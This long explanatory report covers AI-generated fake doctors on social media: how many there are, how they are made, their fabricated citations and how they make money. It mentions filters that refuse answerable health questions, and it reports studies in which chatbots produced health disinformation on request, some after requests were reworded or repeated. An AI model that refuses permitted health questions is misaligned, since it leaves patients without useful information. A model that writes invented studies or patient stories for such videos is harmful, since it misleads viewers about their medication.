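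Some followers may not be real people, since operators can buy followers in bulk. Maldita.es recorded the follower counts displayed on Instagram, and its published method includes no test of whether they were genuine. The person behind one verified account told Maldita.es reporters that the accounts had "grown organically", but had a good reason to say so, being willing to sell the account for at least $30,000.

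Follower counts can also understate the audience, because the platforms recommend videos to people who don't follow the account. The 25 fake doctors on Instagram had about 110 views for every follower, and several had more than 200. Views measure exposure more directly, but one person can watch a video several times, and a few hits can dominate the total. The YouTube channels average about 19,000 views per video, but one video by "Dr Richard Ben", who describes himself as the number one oncologist, had more than 430,000.

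That video also shows how a view count can miss people who saw the false claim. The claim that cancer would disappear within 24 hours was in the picture advertising the video, while the video itself covered daily habits to prevent cancer after the age of 50. The 430,000 views therefore leave out people who saw the picture and scrolled past, even though its claim was worse than the advice given to those who clicked.

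A view also doesn't mean that the viewer believed the advice. Some people watch these videos because they find them absurd, or because the next one played automatically. The comments thanking the doctor show that some viewers were convinced, but commenters are a small and unrepresentative part of an audience.

### A minimum, not a share

Science Feedback found its 18 TikTok accounts in only a few hours. There are probably many more, but we can't estimate how many from the speed of the search, because the first 18 may have been the easiest to find.

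For the same reason, the table cannot show that YouTube has more fake doctors than TikTok. The YouTube investigation used a scraping tool in 33 languages, while the TikTok one was a short search in English. The reporters who studied Instagram and YouTube said that more accounts existed, but that each sample "does represent the phenomenon". That claim seems too strong. On Instagram, they started with profiles that appeared in their feeds and then looked among those profiles' followers. This is a sensible way to find similar accounts, but it doesn't produce a representative sample, so the share of doctors among the accounts they missed might be quite different from 10%.

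The way reporters confirm that a character is AI-made creates another bias. Maldita.es relied partly on Google's Gemini, which can detect the SynthID watermark in material made with Google's tools. The reporters also looked for visible watermarks, AI labels and common AI mistakes, such as impossible limbs. A careful operator who used another company's software, removed the visible watermarks and added no label would be much harder to catch.

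The accounts' opening dates are also weak evidence of growth. Operators opened 77% of the YouTube channels after the start of 2025, and 77% of the Instagram profiles in the first half of 2026. But the reporters could only date accounts that still existed when they looked. Platforms remove accounts, and some of those listed had disappeared by the time the articles came out, so older ones may be missing because they had more time to get caught. An account can also be older than its AI content. One YouTube channel with a fake doctor dates from July 2006, long before AI could have generated her. The 237 channels from before 2025 have around 45% of all the subscribers, some of whom may have signed up for completely different content.

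The 1,046 channels could be a large or tiny share of the health advice on YouTube, because the count has no denominator. Hallam's study had a denominator but did not count fake doctors.

### How many operators are there?

Two hundred and fifty accounts could belong to one company or to 250 people with the same idea. To find out, investigators look for things the accounts share, some of which are much better evidence of a common owner than others.

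*Paco, Sofía y Eduardo no existen* (Díaz-Merry, 2026), an investigation by VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking team of Spain's public broadcaster, covers three AI-generated influencers who sold books of home remedies on Instagram. None was presented as a doctor. "Sofía Salud en Casa" had more than 240,000 followers, "Eduardo Holístico Vida" more than 200,000 and "Paco del Campo" more than a million. According to the English version, Polskie Radio's *Paco, Sofía and Eduardo don't exist* (2026), the websites selling Sofía's and Eduardo's books listed the same e-mail address and postal address in Seville. Both books cost €12.99, and both characters announced a discount for "48 hours only".

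A shared e-mail address for customers' questions is strong evidence of a connection, because a seller has little reason to send customers to a stranger's inbox. The connection to Paco is weaker. He repeated the same message about avocados, but his book cost €12.95 and Díaz-Merry reports no shared address. Meta removed Sofía's and Eduardo's profiles but kept Paco's, saying it broke no rules and "differs slightly" from the others. Meta may have had information about who ran it that the reporters could not see.

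Maldita.es' *The coordinated network of 250 AI slop accounts on Instagram* (2026) claims more broadly that the whole collection shows signs of coordination. Its best evidence is that the sales websites of Monk Chen and Fray Lorenzo, a fictional friar, were identical, with the same price of €9.99, supposed original price of €19.99 and review by a "María R." This suggests one operator, though two operators using the same website template could also end up with nearly identical pages.

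Selling the same product is weaker evidence that accounts are connected, because unconnected affiliates can sell it too. Several accounts sold *200 Natural Solutions for Everyday Problems*, and the reporters could find no trace of its named author, Marina López. Their articles put the number of these accounts at 10, 11 and 23, partly because one article covers only Maldita.es' *Doctors, quacks, and healers* (2026), a set of 50 Spanish-language profiles. The commission codes in the accounts' Amazon links would be stronger evidence, since two accounts with the same code would at least be earning money for the same affiliate.

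Another argument for coordination is that 57.4% of the accounts followed others in the collection. But the reporters found some of the accounts by searching the followers of those they already had, so such connections were bound to be common. Judging the figure would require a comparison with accounts found another way, or with ordinary wellness influencers, who also follow one another.

The profiles also followed the same formula, stating who the expert is, why to trust them, what followers will gain, and where to click. More than 95% used emojis. Daniel Fernández-Viagas, the cybersecurity expert who advised the reporters, saw this as a sign of templates, but he also pointed out that such templates are publicly available. People who have never met could therefore produce nearly identical profiles.

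Copying makes scripts even less reliable as evidence that accounts share an operator. Science Feedback noticed shared pictures, similar names and similar designs among the TikTok accounts it examined, but repeated Indicator's warning that these operators "often copy scripts or rip entire videos from each other". The Spanish material contains a likely example. Sofía recommended crushed ginger on the foot for knee and back pain, and so did "Paulina", a different AI character who appeared in front of an American flag and several diplomas. One operator may have used the script twice, or one may have taken it from another, but the videos alone don't show which.

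It took seven newsrooms, using company records and interviews with former employees, to connect dozens of companies in the Kilo investigation. This worked partly because there was a registered company to find, whereas a person with a few Instagram accounts and an affiliate code leaves no such records.

### What the platforms could measure

The platforms already have most of the missing information. They know which logged-in users watched which videos, so they could count each person once. They also have login records, as well as payment details for advertisers and paying subscribers. These records would identify accounts with the same owner much better than emojis do.

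The platforms publish more limited figures. TikTok told Science Feedback that, of the content it removed in the third quarter of 2025, it took down 99.3% before anyone reported it. That figure leaves out fake doctors who stay online, so it doesn't show what share of them TikTok catches. Meta publishes how often it shows an advertisement in the EU, but has no comparable figures for the United States or Canada. The 400 million therefore excludes the United States, which former Kilo employees told Silverman was the company's main market.

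A platform could measure the share of health viewing that goes to fake AI doctors by drawing a random sample of views of health videos and letting independent researchers classify them. Sampling views is better than sampling videos, because most videos have very small audiences. The sample would not have to be enormous. If 1% of views went to fake doctors, a sample of 10,000 would include about 100 of them, with a margin of sampling error of about ±0.2 percentage points. The researchers would still have to publish an error rate for their classifications, which Hallam did not do.

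Without such access, outsiders could use a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams search independently, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total. If each team finds 100 accounts and 20 are on both lists, the estimate is 100 × 100 / 20, or 500. But the same recommendation systems would show both teams the most popular accounts, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The result would probably be a minimum, though a more useful one than a list from a single search.

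## How is a fake doctor's video made, and where does its advice come from?

The advice in these videos seems to come mostly from language models, the kind of AI that writes text in products such as ChatGPT. A person types instructions, called a prompt, and the model writes a script for the fake doctor to speak. The best evidence about these prompts comes from Sumter, who found YouTube channel makers trading prompts that ask for fictional studies and patients.

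### From a name to an upload

A fake doctor's video starts with an invented doctor, often one with a long career. Sumter's main example, "Dr. Claire Whitmore", is supposedly a cardiac surgeon with 20 years of experience. Her channel had more than 140,000 subscribers and 7 million views. On the YouTube channels Maldita.es collected, a "Dr António" claims over 25 years of medical experience and a "Dr Vega" claims more than ten in emergency care.

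AI may also supply the fake doctor's name. In May 2026, Sumter asked ChatGPT 100 times for a convincing female doctor's name for an AI-generated persona on a senior health channel. It usually offered several names. The first name "Claire" appeared in 19% of the runs, the surname "Whitmore" in 23%, and the full "Dr. Claire Whitmore" in 7%. The most frequent suggestion was "Dr. Laura Bennett", at 41%. Sumter then searched social media for the other common suggestions and found fake AI doctors using every one.

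Seven percent is a notable share because someone inventing a name unaided would be very unlikely to choose that one. Sumter's test can't rule out that ChatGPT learned the name from the channel, which was already popular by then. But the simpler explanation is that the operators asked a chatbot for a name, as they seem to have done for much else.

The name helped them because a real doctor with a similar name works at a university medical school. She is not a cardiac surgeon and has nothing to do with the channel, but some viewers found her in a web search and defended the videos in the comments. A quick search can therefore falsely reassure viewers even when the doctor is invented. Sumter first thought the similarity was a deliberate trick, but after the name test he thought it was probably luck. Science Feedback also found French-language YouTube channels that sometimes used the names of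 real doctors.

The next step is to create the title and the thumbnail, the small picture that advertises a video. The prompts Sumter collected ask for titles that frighten older people about their health while still sounding credible. A model writes the script only after this step. Many YouTubers choose a title first, which does little harm in entertainment. But if the title makes a baseless medical claim, the model has to either back away from the claim in the script or make up support for it.

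Some channels back away from their own claims, as "Dr Richard Ben" did with his 24-hour cancer cure. Similarly, "Dr Laura Mendoza" promised only in a thumbnail that viewers could "say goodbye to Alzheimer's" by eating certain fruits. Dr. Claire's scripts more often included support for her claims.

Script length depends on where the video will appear. ESET's *Deepfake 'doctors' take to TikTok to peddle bogus cures* describes a talking avatar, often in a corner of the screen, that gives a few natural health or beauty tips. Dr. Claire's videos average nearly 40 minutes, which leaves far more room for studies and patient stories. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls the use of fluent medical terms and fabricated citations "clinical language shielding". The idea is that viewers take the language as a sign of competence and examine the claim less closely.

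Software then reads the script aloud and provides a speaker whose mouth moves with the words. The Daily Dot traced many of the TikTok doctors it described to an app called Captions. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the company behind the app claimed 100,000 daily users and more than 3 million videos a month, though these figures cover every kind of video.

A channel can also give health advice without showing a doctor. Senior Secrets, a YouTube channel with 321,000 subscribers, combined stock footage and simple cartoons with a narrator whose voice was probably AI-generated. Its most popular video told people over 60 to do five exercises instead of walking, supposedly on the advice of a top heart surgeon. Jonathan Jarry, a science communicator at McGill University, examined the channel in late 2025 in *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues*, written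 for the McGill Office for Science and Society. Jarry says in *How AI videos are deceiving Canadians with medical misinformation* that YouTube later removed the channel.

Finally, the operators assemble the parts, upload the video and often post similar material elsewhere. "Dr Camille Reyes", whose YouTube channel dates from June 2026, links to a Facebook account of the same name. Her YouTube videos carry an AI label, but those on Facebook do not. Changing the language can also leave traces. "Dr. Marc Belland" is supposedly a urologist in France, but he speaks English with French subtitles, and one viewer asked why.

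### Who does the work?

People still choose the subject, provide the prompts and collect the money, but they can automate nearly everything else. Sumter found online courses and paid chat groups that promise to automate a channel from the first idea to its daily management. These courses and groups teach the same method for Bible stories, baby animals and police body-camera footage. Medicine is one of many profitable subjects, and nobody involved needs any medical knowledge.

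Jarry thinks many of the channels he examined come from content farms in Vietnam, where people without medical training write prompts for ChatGPT or Gemini. He wrote to five channels and received one reply, in Vietnamese, from a channel that had published 304 English-language videos in a few months. Some other channels' videos had location tags in Vietnamese, including the words for "United States" and "France".

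These tags are better evidence of the uploader's language than of their location. Jarry acknowledges that the map coordinates attached to the videos are unreliable; one video's coordinates pointed to Lahore, Pakistan. Sumter is more cautious, writing that any particular channel could belong to a content farm or to one person working from a bedroom.

### Altering footage of a real doctor

To impersonate a real doctor, scammers need recordings of that doctor. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* describes scammers using television interviews, educational videos, speeches and radio recordings to train AI models on a physician's face and voice. Software can then produce new speech in the copied voice and redraw the lips to match. The room, the clothes and most of the gestures may be unchanged from the original video.

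The doctor's name and reputation are also real, so the scammers have less to invent. EMARKETER's *AI doctor deepfakes are surging on social media* describes an altered TikTok video that showed Gemma Newman, a British family doctor, selling vitamin B12 and beetroot capsules. Another scammer made the endocrinologist Robert Lustig appear to endorse an unapproved liquid weight-loss drug. A language model can write these scripts too, but the words have to suit a person some viewers already know.

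The two methods also leave different evidence. Anyone who finds the original of an altered video can show what the doctor actually said, as with the podcast clip behind the Rajan advertisement. Stock avatars have no such original, but the same face often appears in other videos. "Violet", from the Captions library, appeared in many clips as a gynaecological expert.

### Checking 101 videos

Sumter tried to check everything Dr. Claire says. He transcribed 101 videos with speech-recognition software, used the language model Claude to pick out possible claims, and then checked the claims and citations by hand. He counted 2,276 claims, but only 456 were distinct, so each appeared about five times on average.

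The scripts cited a study or journal by name 235 times. Sumter could match only 28 of these citations (12%) to a real source. Many of the rest matched nothing, some combined details from several sources, and others were too vague to identify. Some of the vague ones may refer to real papers, so Sumter's claim that only those 28 exist is slightly too strong.

Jarry's smaller check had a similar result. He looked up every reference listed with the most popular videos of four channels and found that five of the 65 were real. Together, the two men could trace 33 of 300 references, or 11%. Neither chose channels at random, so this may not be the rate for fake doctors in general. But they worked separately and on different channels, so Dr. Claire is unlikely to be an exception.

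The fake papers Jarry found looked fairly convincing at first. The journal, volume and issue usually existed, and only the article was missing. The exercise video on Senior Secrets relied on a "groundbreaking" 2024 study from Copenhagen, supposedly in the *Scandinavian Journal of Medicine & Science in Sports*. Jarry found the issue but no such article. Often the only listed authors were institutions, such as a "Mayo Clinic Center for Aging", which is very unusual for a research paper.

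A false citation removes the reason the viewer was given to believe the advice, but the advice may still be true. Another channel, Senior Book, said that adding flaxseed to oatmeal lowers blood pressure as effectively as medication, and cited a University of Toronto study that Jarry could not find. A real analysis of several trials did conclude that whole flaxseed may reduce blood pressure. But none of those trials compared it with medication, and the claim that it works equally well is the part that might persuade someone to stop taking their pills.

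### The blood pressure video

Dr. Claire's most popular video, with 1.1 million views, lasts 44 minutes and argues that high blood pressure is good for people as they get older. It cites four studies, but Sumter found that three of them don't exist. The fourth, a large American trial called SPRINT, contradicts this claim.

SPRINT randomly assigned 9,361 people with an increased risk of heart disease to a target systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of either below 120 or below 140. In 2015 the trial's sponsor stopped the treatment phase early because the group with the lower target was doing clearly better.

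The results for people aged 75 and over are the most relevant to the video. Over about three years, 73 of the 1,317 older people with the lower target died, compared with 107 of the 1,319 with the higher one. The risk of death was about a third lower, but the absolute difference was 2.6 percentage points, from 8.1% to 5.5%. Doctors would have to treat about 41 such patients for three years to prevent one death.

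The lower target also had disadvantages. Among older participants whose kidneys were healthy at the start, 37 in the lower-target group had a large drop in kidney function, compared with 13 in the other group. Fainting and dangerously low blood pressure were also slightly more common, although those differences could have been due to chance. Falls that caused injury were not more common.

SPRINT also left out people with diabetes, people who had already had a stroke, and nursing-home residents, so doctors have good reason to ask whether its results apply to these groups. The video opens with a "brand new" study of 15,000 people over 75 that supposedly included people with diabetes, previous strokes and frailty. Such a study would fill some of the most important gaps in SPRINT, but Sumter found only a paper with a similar name, nearly 15 years old, which covered 2,340 people over 65 and came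 nowhere near supporting the video's claim.

### Where doctors do disagree

There is a real debate about how far to lower blood pressure in very old people. ACC (2025), a summary from the American College of Cardiology, reports that the latest US guideline kept its target of below 130/80. But KFF Health News notes that blood pressure may be a low priority for frail nursing-home residents with dementia, or for cancer patients. It also describes an analysis by geriatrician Sei Lee and colleagues, who found that 200 older patients would need intensive treatment for 1.7 years to prevent one stroke. Lee thinks lowering very high blood pressure matters more than lowering a reading of 130 to below 120.

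The strongest reason for concern used to be an observational study of nursing-home residents aged 80 and over. Those with a systolic pressure below 130 who took more than one blood pressure drug died at twice the rate of the others. This could mean that the drugs were harming them, or that people who are already dying tend to have low blood pressure.

Benetos and colleagues (2025) tested this in a French trial called RETREAT-FRAIL, with 1,048 nursing-home residents whose average age was 90. Doctors gradually withdrew some of the blood pressure drugs from half of the residents, while the rest continued with usual care. In the withdrawal group, 61.7% died, compared with 60.2% in the usual-care group. The results are compatible with withdrawal lowering the risk of death by as much as 14% or raising it by as much as 21%. Blood pressure differed by only about four points between the groups, so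 the trial provides little evidence about the effects of a large rise.

The researchers had hoped to reduce deaths by a quarter, and the trial failed to do so. A writer for GeriPal, a site about geriatric medicine, saw the result as good news because very old patients could apparently take fewer pills without dying sooner. Both readings are reasonable. However, in the trial a doctor removed one drug at a time and restarted treatment if systolic pressure reached 160, whereas some of the people commenting on Dr. Claire's videos said they had stopped their medication on their own.

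An honest video could therefore have argued that some frail people in their eighties and nineties take too many blood pressure drugs. Dr. Claire's script instead tells the story of Eleanor, a 78-year-old who supposedly died because her doctor considered 120 over 80 healthy for her. It describes her as active and independent, so she resembles the participants in SPRINT much more than the residents in the French trial.

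Stories like Eleanor's take up nearly 17 of the 44 minutes. In most of them, patients who follow their own doctor's advice die or become disabled, while those who listen to Dr. Claire stay well. The script uses fewer than 40 words to tell viewers to discuss their target with their doctor. It then suggests finding another doctor if the first one won't agree to a higher target. Requests to like, comment and subscribe take up about 500 words.

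### Did anyone ask for the false studies?

Language models sometimes make up sources even when nobody wants them to, which researchers call hallucination. Jarry attributes the missing papers to it, and compares them with the non-existent cases that lawyers have submitted to courts after relying on AI. On this account, the operators ask for a script with references and never bother to check whether the references are real.

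Sumter expected to find the same thing, but changed his mind after reading the prompts. One contains an instruction to invent a statistic from a "fictional but credible study". Others include instructions to make up a patient with a name, an age and a background, whose life the doctor's advice transforms. He found similar instructions throughout the prompts that channel makers were sharing. When a model follows them, the resulting falsehoods are what the user asked for, not model errors.

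Sumter could not show that Dr. Claire's operators used any of these prompts. His evidence is that her scripts closely resemble what the prompts would produce. In 101 videos, she mentions 281 invented patients, nearly three per video, including 36 Margarets and 11 Harolds. Both names appear as examples in the prompts.

The names are weaker evidence than they look, because ChatGPT may often produce "Margaret" for older women whether or not the name appears in the prompt. In Sumter's own name test, it suggested "Dr. Margaret Ellis" in 38% of the runs. Dr. Claire's patients also include 22 Roberts and 20 Thomases.

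The missing studies can't settle the question either, because a model can invent studies whether or not it is told to. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked seven language-model services, using models from early 2025, for false health statements, each with two references from reputable journals. Although they told the models to verify that the references were authentic, between 39% and 73% were invented, depending on the model.

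The stories about patients are harder to explain as an accident. Dr. Claire doesn't exist, so every story she tells about treating a patient must be fiction, and the channel's operators know this even if they don't know whether a cited study is real. Baydili and colleagues make a related distinction between a model's hallucination and a person's decision to present fabricated material as genuine evidence, which can amount to disinformation. Even if all the channel's false citations began as hallucinations, the operators were knowingly presenting invented experience as real.

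The two explanations call for different remedies. If the false studies are hallucinations, more accurate models should produce fewer of them. If operators are asking for them, a better model may just write a more convincing study, so it would need to refuse the request.

### Will current models refuse?

In an early study from 2025, described by Baydili and colleagues, researchers instructed five language models to give misleading answers to health questions, and 88 of 100 answers contained disinformation. That figure does not measure the error rate in ordinary use, and companies have since replaced the models. In another early experiment, researchers used a public model to produce 102 false articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes.

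The most useful recent comparison is *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026). In late November 2025, the researchers asked six popular chatbots for articles supporting well-known falsehoods, such as the claims that vaccines cause autism or that sunscreen causes cancer. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact, without a correction or disclaimer. The table shows the results of asking each chatbot directly 30 times.

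| Chatbot | Disinformation in November 2025 | Any disinformation in the 2023 test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0 of 30 | Yes |
| Claude | 0 of 30 | No |
| Gemini | 0 of 30 | Yes, as Bard |
| Copilot | 14 of 30 (47%) | No |
| Meta AI | 14 of 30 (47%) | Yes, with an older Llama model on another service |
| Grok | 19 of 30 (63%) | Not tested |

ChatGPT and Gemini had improved since 2023, while Copilot had become worse. Copilot was running GPT-5 and ChatGPT the closely related GPT-5.1, so the difference between them probably comes more from the safeguards around each model than from the underlying technology. When the researchers tried less direct requests, ChatGPT and Claude still produced no disinformation, but several others did worse, including Gemini, which had refused every direct request.

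ChatGPT and Claude each passed all 90 tests, but if those were a random sample of possible requests, the tests could easily have missed a failure rate of up to about 3%. An operator can also repeat or reword a refused request. When Yang and colleagues did this, making up to four attempts at each request, DeepSeek-R1 eventually wrote disinformation in 49 of 50 cases, and GPT-4o with reasoning, used through Copilot, did so in 35 of 50. Some of their topics were debatable, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, so not all of those answers were clearly false.

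Sumter's description of Dr. Claire as "a ChatGPT subscription masquerading as a cardiac surgeon" seems to conflict with ChatGPT's clean result, but he did not establish which model wrote her scripts, and it may have been a different one. The requests also differed. The claim that vaccines cause autism is a famous falsehood that a chatbot can easily detect, whereas a script about the best blood pressure after 75 covers a legitimate subject, and its false study may be the only clear sign that something is wrong.

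OpenAI's rules forbid using its models to promote misleading treatments or health products for profit, according to *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots on the web. But a chatbot usually has only the request to go on. A novelist might also ask for a fictional study or a patient called Margaret, and the model can't detect whether the user will later post the result as a surgeon's advice.

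Blocking whole subjects can also leave patients without useful information. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* looks at this problem in models that decline questions they could safely answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent requests related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a different model. A filter this broad could flag an honest question about blood pressure pills and still miss a fake doctor's script that reads like ordinary health advice.

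The results from November 2025 do not show how models released since then respond to such requests. Even if the best models refused, operators could use others. DeepSeek's models, for instance, are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computer without the filters a company can put around an online chatbot.

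## Who makes money from fake AI doctors, and how?

Fake AI doctors can earn money for the people who make the videos, the companies whose products they advertise and the platforms that show them. Others earn money by teaching the method. The largest publicly described payments are commissions on supplements.

| Source of income | Who pays | What they pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliate commission | The company selling the product | Each sale through the video maker's link |
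| Share of advertising | YouTube, from what advertisers pay it | Advertisements shown with the videos |
| TikTok's Creator Rewards Program | TikTok | Views that meet its conditions |
| E-books | Viewers | A digital file |
| Own-brand supplements | Viewers | The product |
| Sale of an account | Another operator | The account and its followers |
| Courses and paid chat groups | People who want to make such videos | Instructions and prompts |

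One operator can use several of these at once. Some companies also buy ads directly, as Kilo grupė did on Facebook and Instagram, and the platform then earns money even if nobody buys the product.

### Payment for views

YouTube shares advertising revenue with the channels in its Partner Program. Sumter puts the rate for medical videos at up to $10 to $20 per thousand views. Dr. Claire Whitmore's channel had 7 million views after about six months, so at that rate it would have earned $70,000 to $140,000.

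Only YouTube and the channel's operators know the real figure. This estimate could be too high, since it assumes that YouTube paid for the channel's views from the start, and Sumter's "up to" suggests that many medical videos earn less. But the channel was still growing, so a full year could bring in more.

Most channels probably earn far less than Dr. Claire's. The 1,046 YouTube channels that Maldita.es listed averaged about 1.8 million views, which would be worth roughly $18,000 to $35,000 over a channel's lifetime. Even that is probably too high for a typical channel, because a few popular ones raise the average and advertisers pay much less to reach viewers in some countries. This income may also be shrinking. According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, YouTube does not want to reward people who use AI-generated personas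 to give medical advice.

TikTok pays for views through its Creator Rewards Program. TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) requires members to be at least 18 and to have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Their videos must be original and more than a minute long. Most of the fake-doctor accounts that Science Feedback found on TikTok had many times the required number of followers, and the videos it analysed were long enough. The programme is open in only eight countries, including the United States, Britain and Brazil, but Science Feedback notes that people elsewhere can fake their location.

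TikTok's payments are much smaller than YouTube's. Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok's Creator Rewards Program* cites an estimate of $0.40 to $1.00 or more per thousand views. TikTok counts only unique views of more than five seconds from its main recommendation feed. At those rates, 14 million views would bring in $5,600 to $14,000 if every view counted.

TikTok's formula also gives more weight to videos that match popular searches. This might help explain why Hallam found so many signs of AI under "health tips", but it did not check whether those accounts were in the programme.

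Fake doctor videos may not be eligible for TikTok's Creator Rewards Program. Storrito's *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility* states that TikTok excludes videos made entirely with AI, but acknowledges that TikTok has published no precise threshold. Storrito sells a tool for scheduling Instagram stories, so it is a weak source for TikTok's rules. If Storrito is right, an operator who labels a video as AI-generated could lose the payment. The accounts that Science Feedback found generally had no such labels, although leaving them off can also get a member expelled from the programme.

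### Books, accounts and courses

An e-book needs no manufacturing or storage, and a language model can write it. Dr. Claire's operators sold an e-book for $89 on Gumroad, a site where people sell digital files. Before Gumroad's fees, they would have needed to sell about 790 copies, or one for every 8,900 views, to match the lower estimate of their advertising income. Nobody has published the actual sales figures.

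The book also contained a dangerous mistake. Page 10 lists swollen ankles, sudden weight gain and trouble breathing at night as signs of heart failure and refers readers who have them to Chapter 6, which doesn't exist. Sumter says the sellers deleted bad reviews to keep the book's five-star rating.

Operators can also sell accounts that have many followers. One asked Maldita.es reporters for at least $30,000 for a verified Instagram account, though it may not have sold for that much. Earning $30,000 from TikTok's rewards would take between 30 and 75 million views that TikTok pays for. A buyer gets an existing audience and can change the account's name and subject. Science Feedback warns that buyers may use such accounts for scams or political influence.

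Some operators whose fake doctors sell nothing may be planning to sell the account itself, or they may have tried to make money and failed.

Teaching people to make these videos is a safer business than making them, because the teacher gets paid whether or not the students earn anything. Sumter writes that there are nearly as many YouTubers selling courses and paid chat groups on AI slop as there are slop channels, though this seems to be an impression, not a count. Many of the public claims about income from fake doctors come from people who teach the method or recruit video makers. The figures may be exaggerated, since teachers have a reason to advertise their best month and leave out the videos that nobody watched.

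### The Rosabella videos

In February 2026 Harry Chang, a content creator from New Zealand, explained on YouTube how one AI-generated TikTok video had supposedly made him $67,420. The video advertised a Rosabella supplement, and 404 Media describes how he made it. Chang copied a script from another TikTok account and changed it to suggest that the product was a traditional remedy few Americans knew about. He used Google's video generator, Veo 3, to create a woman in a surgical mask, who pointed at a second AI-generated woman speaking on a stage. The voice generator ElevenLabs read the script.

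The video, titled "Nigerian SECRET to CLEAN LIVER!!", had 1.3 million views. If Chang really received $67,420, he earned about $52 per thousand views, 50 to 130 times the estimated rate for TikTok's rewards. But the comparison is based on one success that he chose to publicise. 404 Media says only that the video "apparently" earned him tens of thousands of dollars.

It is also debatable whether this was a fake doctor. The surgical mask suggests medicine, but the woman who gave the health advice wore a pink dress on a stage. Chang recommended that kind of scene because it resembled a TED Talk and made the speaker look credible. He also preferred old-looking avatars because he thought people saw them as wiser. For a product aimed at a 50-year-old, he said to "make your avatar 50 years old".

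Chang called "elderly health" an "extremely profitable niche", especially in the United States, where he said people buy more health products because they have no free healthcare. But many older Americans have public insurance through Medicare, although it doesn't cover everything. Chang also used "elderly" loosely, saying that people over 35 worry a lot about their health.

Sumter thinks that posing as a doctor is the most effective way to fool older adults, because 74% of the channels he studied did it. But operators copy one another, which could also explain why so many pose as doctors. Chang's advice suggests that makers will use whichever character sells, and Maldita.es found that monk and grandmother characters on Instagram had more followers on average than doctors.

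Mallory DeMille, who makes videos about wellness sales tactics, traced the men behind several of these accounts for "The AI Slop Machine is Worse Than You Think", an episode of the podcast *Conspirituality*. She told 404 Media that they had all come from dropshipping, in which an online shop takes orders for goods that a supplier sends straight to the customer. She thinks they could have sold any product and chose supplements because there was so little oversight.

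One of these men, Luca Washenko, founded Rosabella. In a video recruiting new creators, he said that "we paid out over $400,000 last month to creators" and that some individuals had made more than $300,000, without saying over what period. Nobody has published records that confirm either claim. At an illustrative average commission rate of 20%, $400,000 in commission would mean $2 million in sales that month.

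Washenko also said he was one of the lead coaches on Rosabella's server on Discord, a chat platform. At a meeting for creators, he thanked the people he had been talking to on Discord, then called Chang up and gave him a Rolex. YouTube videos by Chang and videos of the meeting disappeared after 404 Media asked about them.

Rosabella's own statements are hard to reconcile with this. It told 404 Media for an earlier article that it did not use "any AI-generated accounts" to promote its products and that it was popular because of real customers and creators. But its LinkedIn page advertised for an editor to make ten AI videos a day from "preset scripts and styles". The company may have changed its methods between the statement and the advertisement, or its denial may have covered only AI-generated accounts, not AI videos on its own accounts. The advertisement also asked for "compliant" content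 and did not mention doctors.

### Humann's lawsuit

In February 2026 Humann, which sells a beetroot supplement called SuperBeets, sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, for false advertising. Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and advertisements that exaggerated what Rosabella's products could do. Some used paid human influencers, while others showed doctors, "all or nearly all" of whom were AI-generated, according to the complaint.

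In June 2025, for example, an account called "poormaninla" posted a video in which someone in surgical scrubs appears, and then a "doctor" in a white coat recommends the product. Humann says Ambrosia used a private Discord channel to coach the makers of such videos, who earned a commission on each sale through TikTok Shop.

Humann argues that these claims make people distrust other beetroot products, including its own. That could happen, particularly if customers buy Rosabella capsules and notice no benefit. But false praise for beetroot could also lead people to buy Humann's SuperBeets, so the company may find this damage hard to prove. As a competitor, Humann would also gain if the court restricted Rosabella's marketing, and it has a stronger reason to sue than most customers, who each lost only the price of a supplement.

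Ambrosia responded that Humann had not alleged facts plausibly showing that it "induced or materially contributed" to what outside creators did. This argument is about whether Humann's complaint is detailed enough, so the judge could accept it without finding that the doctors were real or the health claims true. If the judge rejects it, Humann will still have to prove its case.

404 Media said it was unclear whether a competitor could win such a lawsuit, and no ruling seems to have been reported since. TikTok Shop has meanwhile banned AI voices from promotional livestreams and videos with shopping links, according to Net Influencer's *TikTok Shop Bans AI Voices, Prerecorded Audio From Promotional Livestreams*. Chang's method would break that rule, and the penalties include restrictions on commission.

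### How can a company benefit from videos it disowns?

A company that sells through creators on commission can say, perhaps truthfully, that it never wrote the false claims in their videos. The creator pays to make the video and chooses what it claims, while the company pays only when somebody buys. The company doesn't have to ask for a fake doctor, because creators can see which videos are popular and copy them, as Chang copied his script. If a false claim sells more capsules than a careful one, the creator and the company both earn more.

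This problem predates AI avatars. *Nutraceuticals and Social Media* (Angotti and Fields, 2024) describes a hypothetical influencer who calls a supplement "better than Zoloft", an antidepressant. The company did not invent the claim, but its marketing team chooses to publicise her post. The team links the post to the company's website and hires affiliates, one of whom repeats the claim to millions of viewers.

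The Discord messages would be the most useful evidence in the Rosabella case. A message telling creators to use a doctor, a script with a false claim, or a correction to a draft would show that Ambrosia was involved in making the videos. General advice about lighting or popular songs would be much weaker evidence. Washenko's boast about being a lead coach makes it harder to believe that the company had no contact with creators, but it doesn't show what he taught them.

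Payment records could help too, because a company that pays creators can see who sells the most. Washenko displayed creators' view counts in his recruitment video, which suggests he followed how well their videos were doing, though he may not have watched the ones with doctors. If Ambrosia received complaints about a particular fake doctor and kept paying the person responsible, it could hardly claim ignorance. Its defence would be stronger if it had banned fake doctors and dropped creators who used them.

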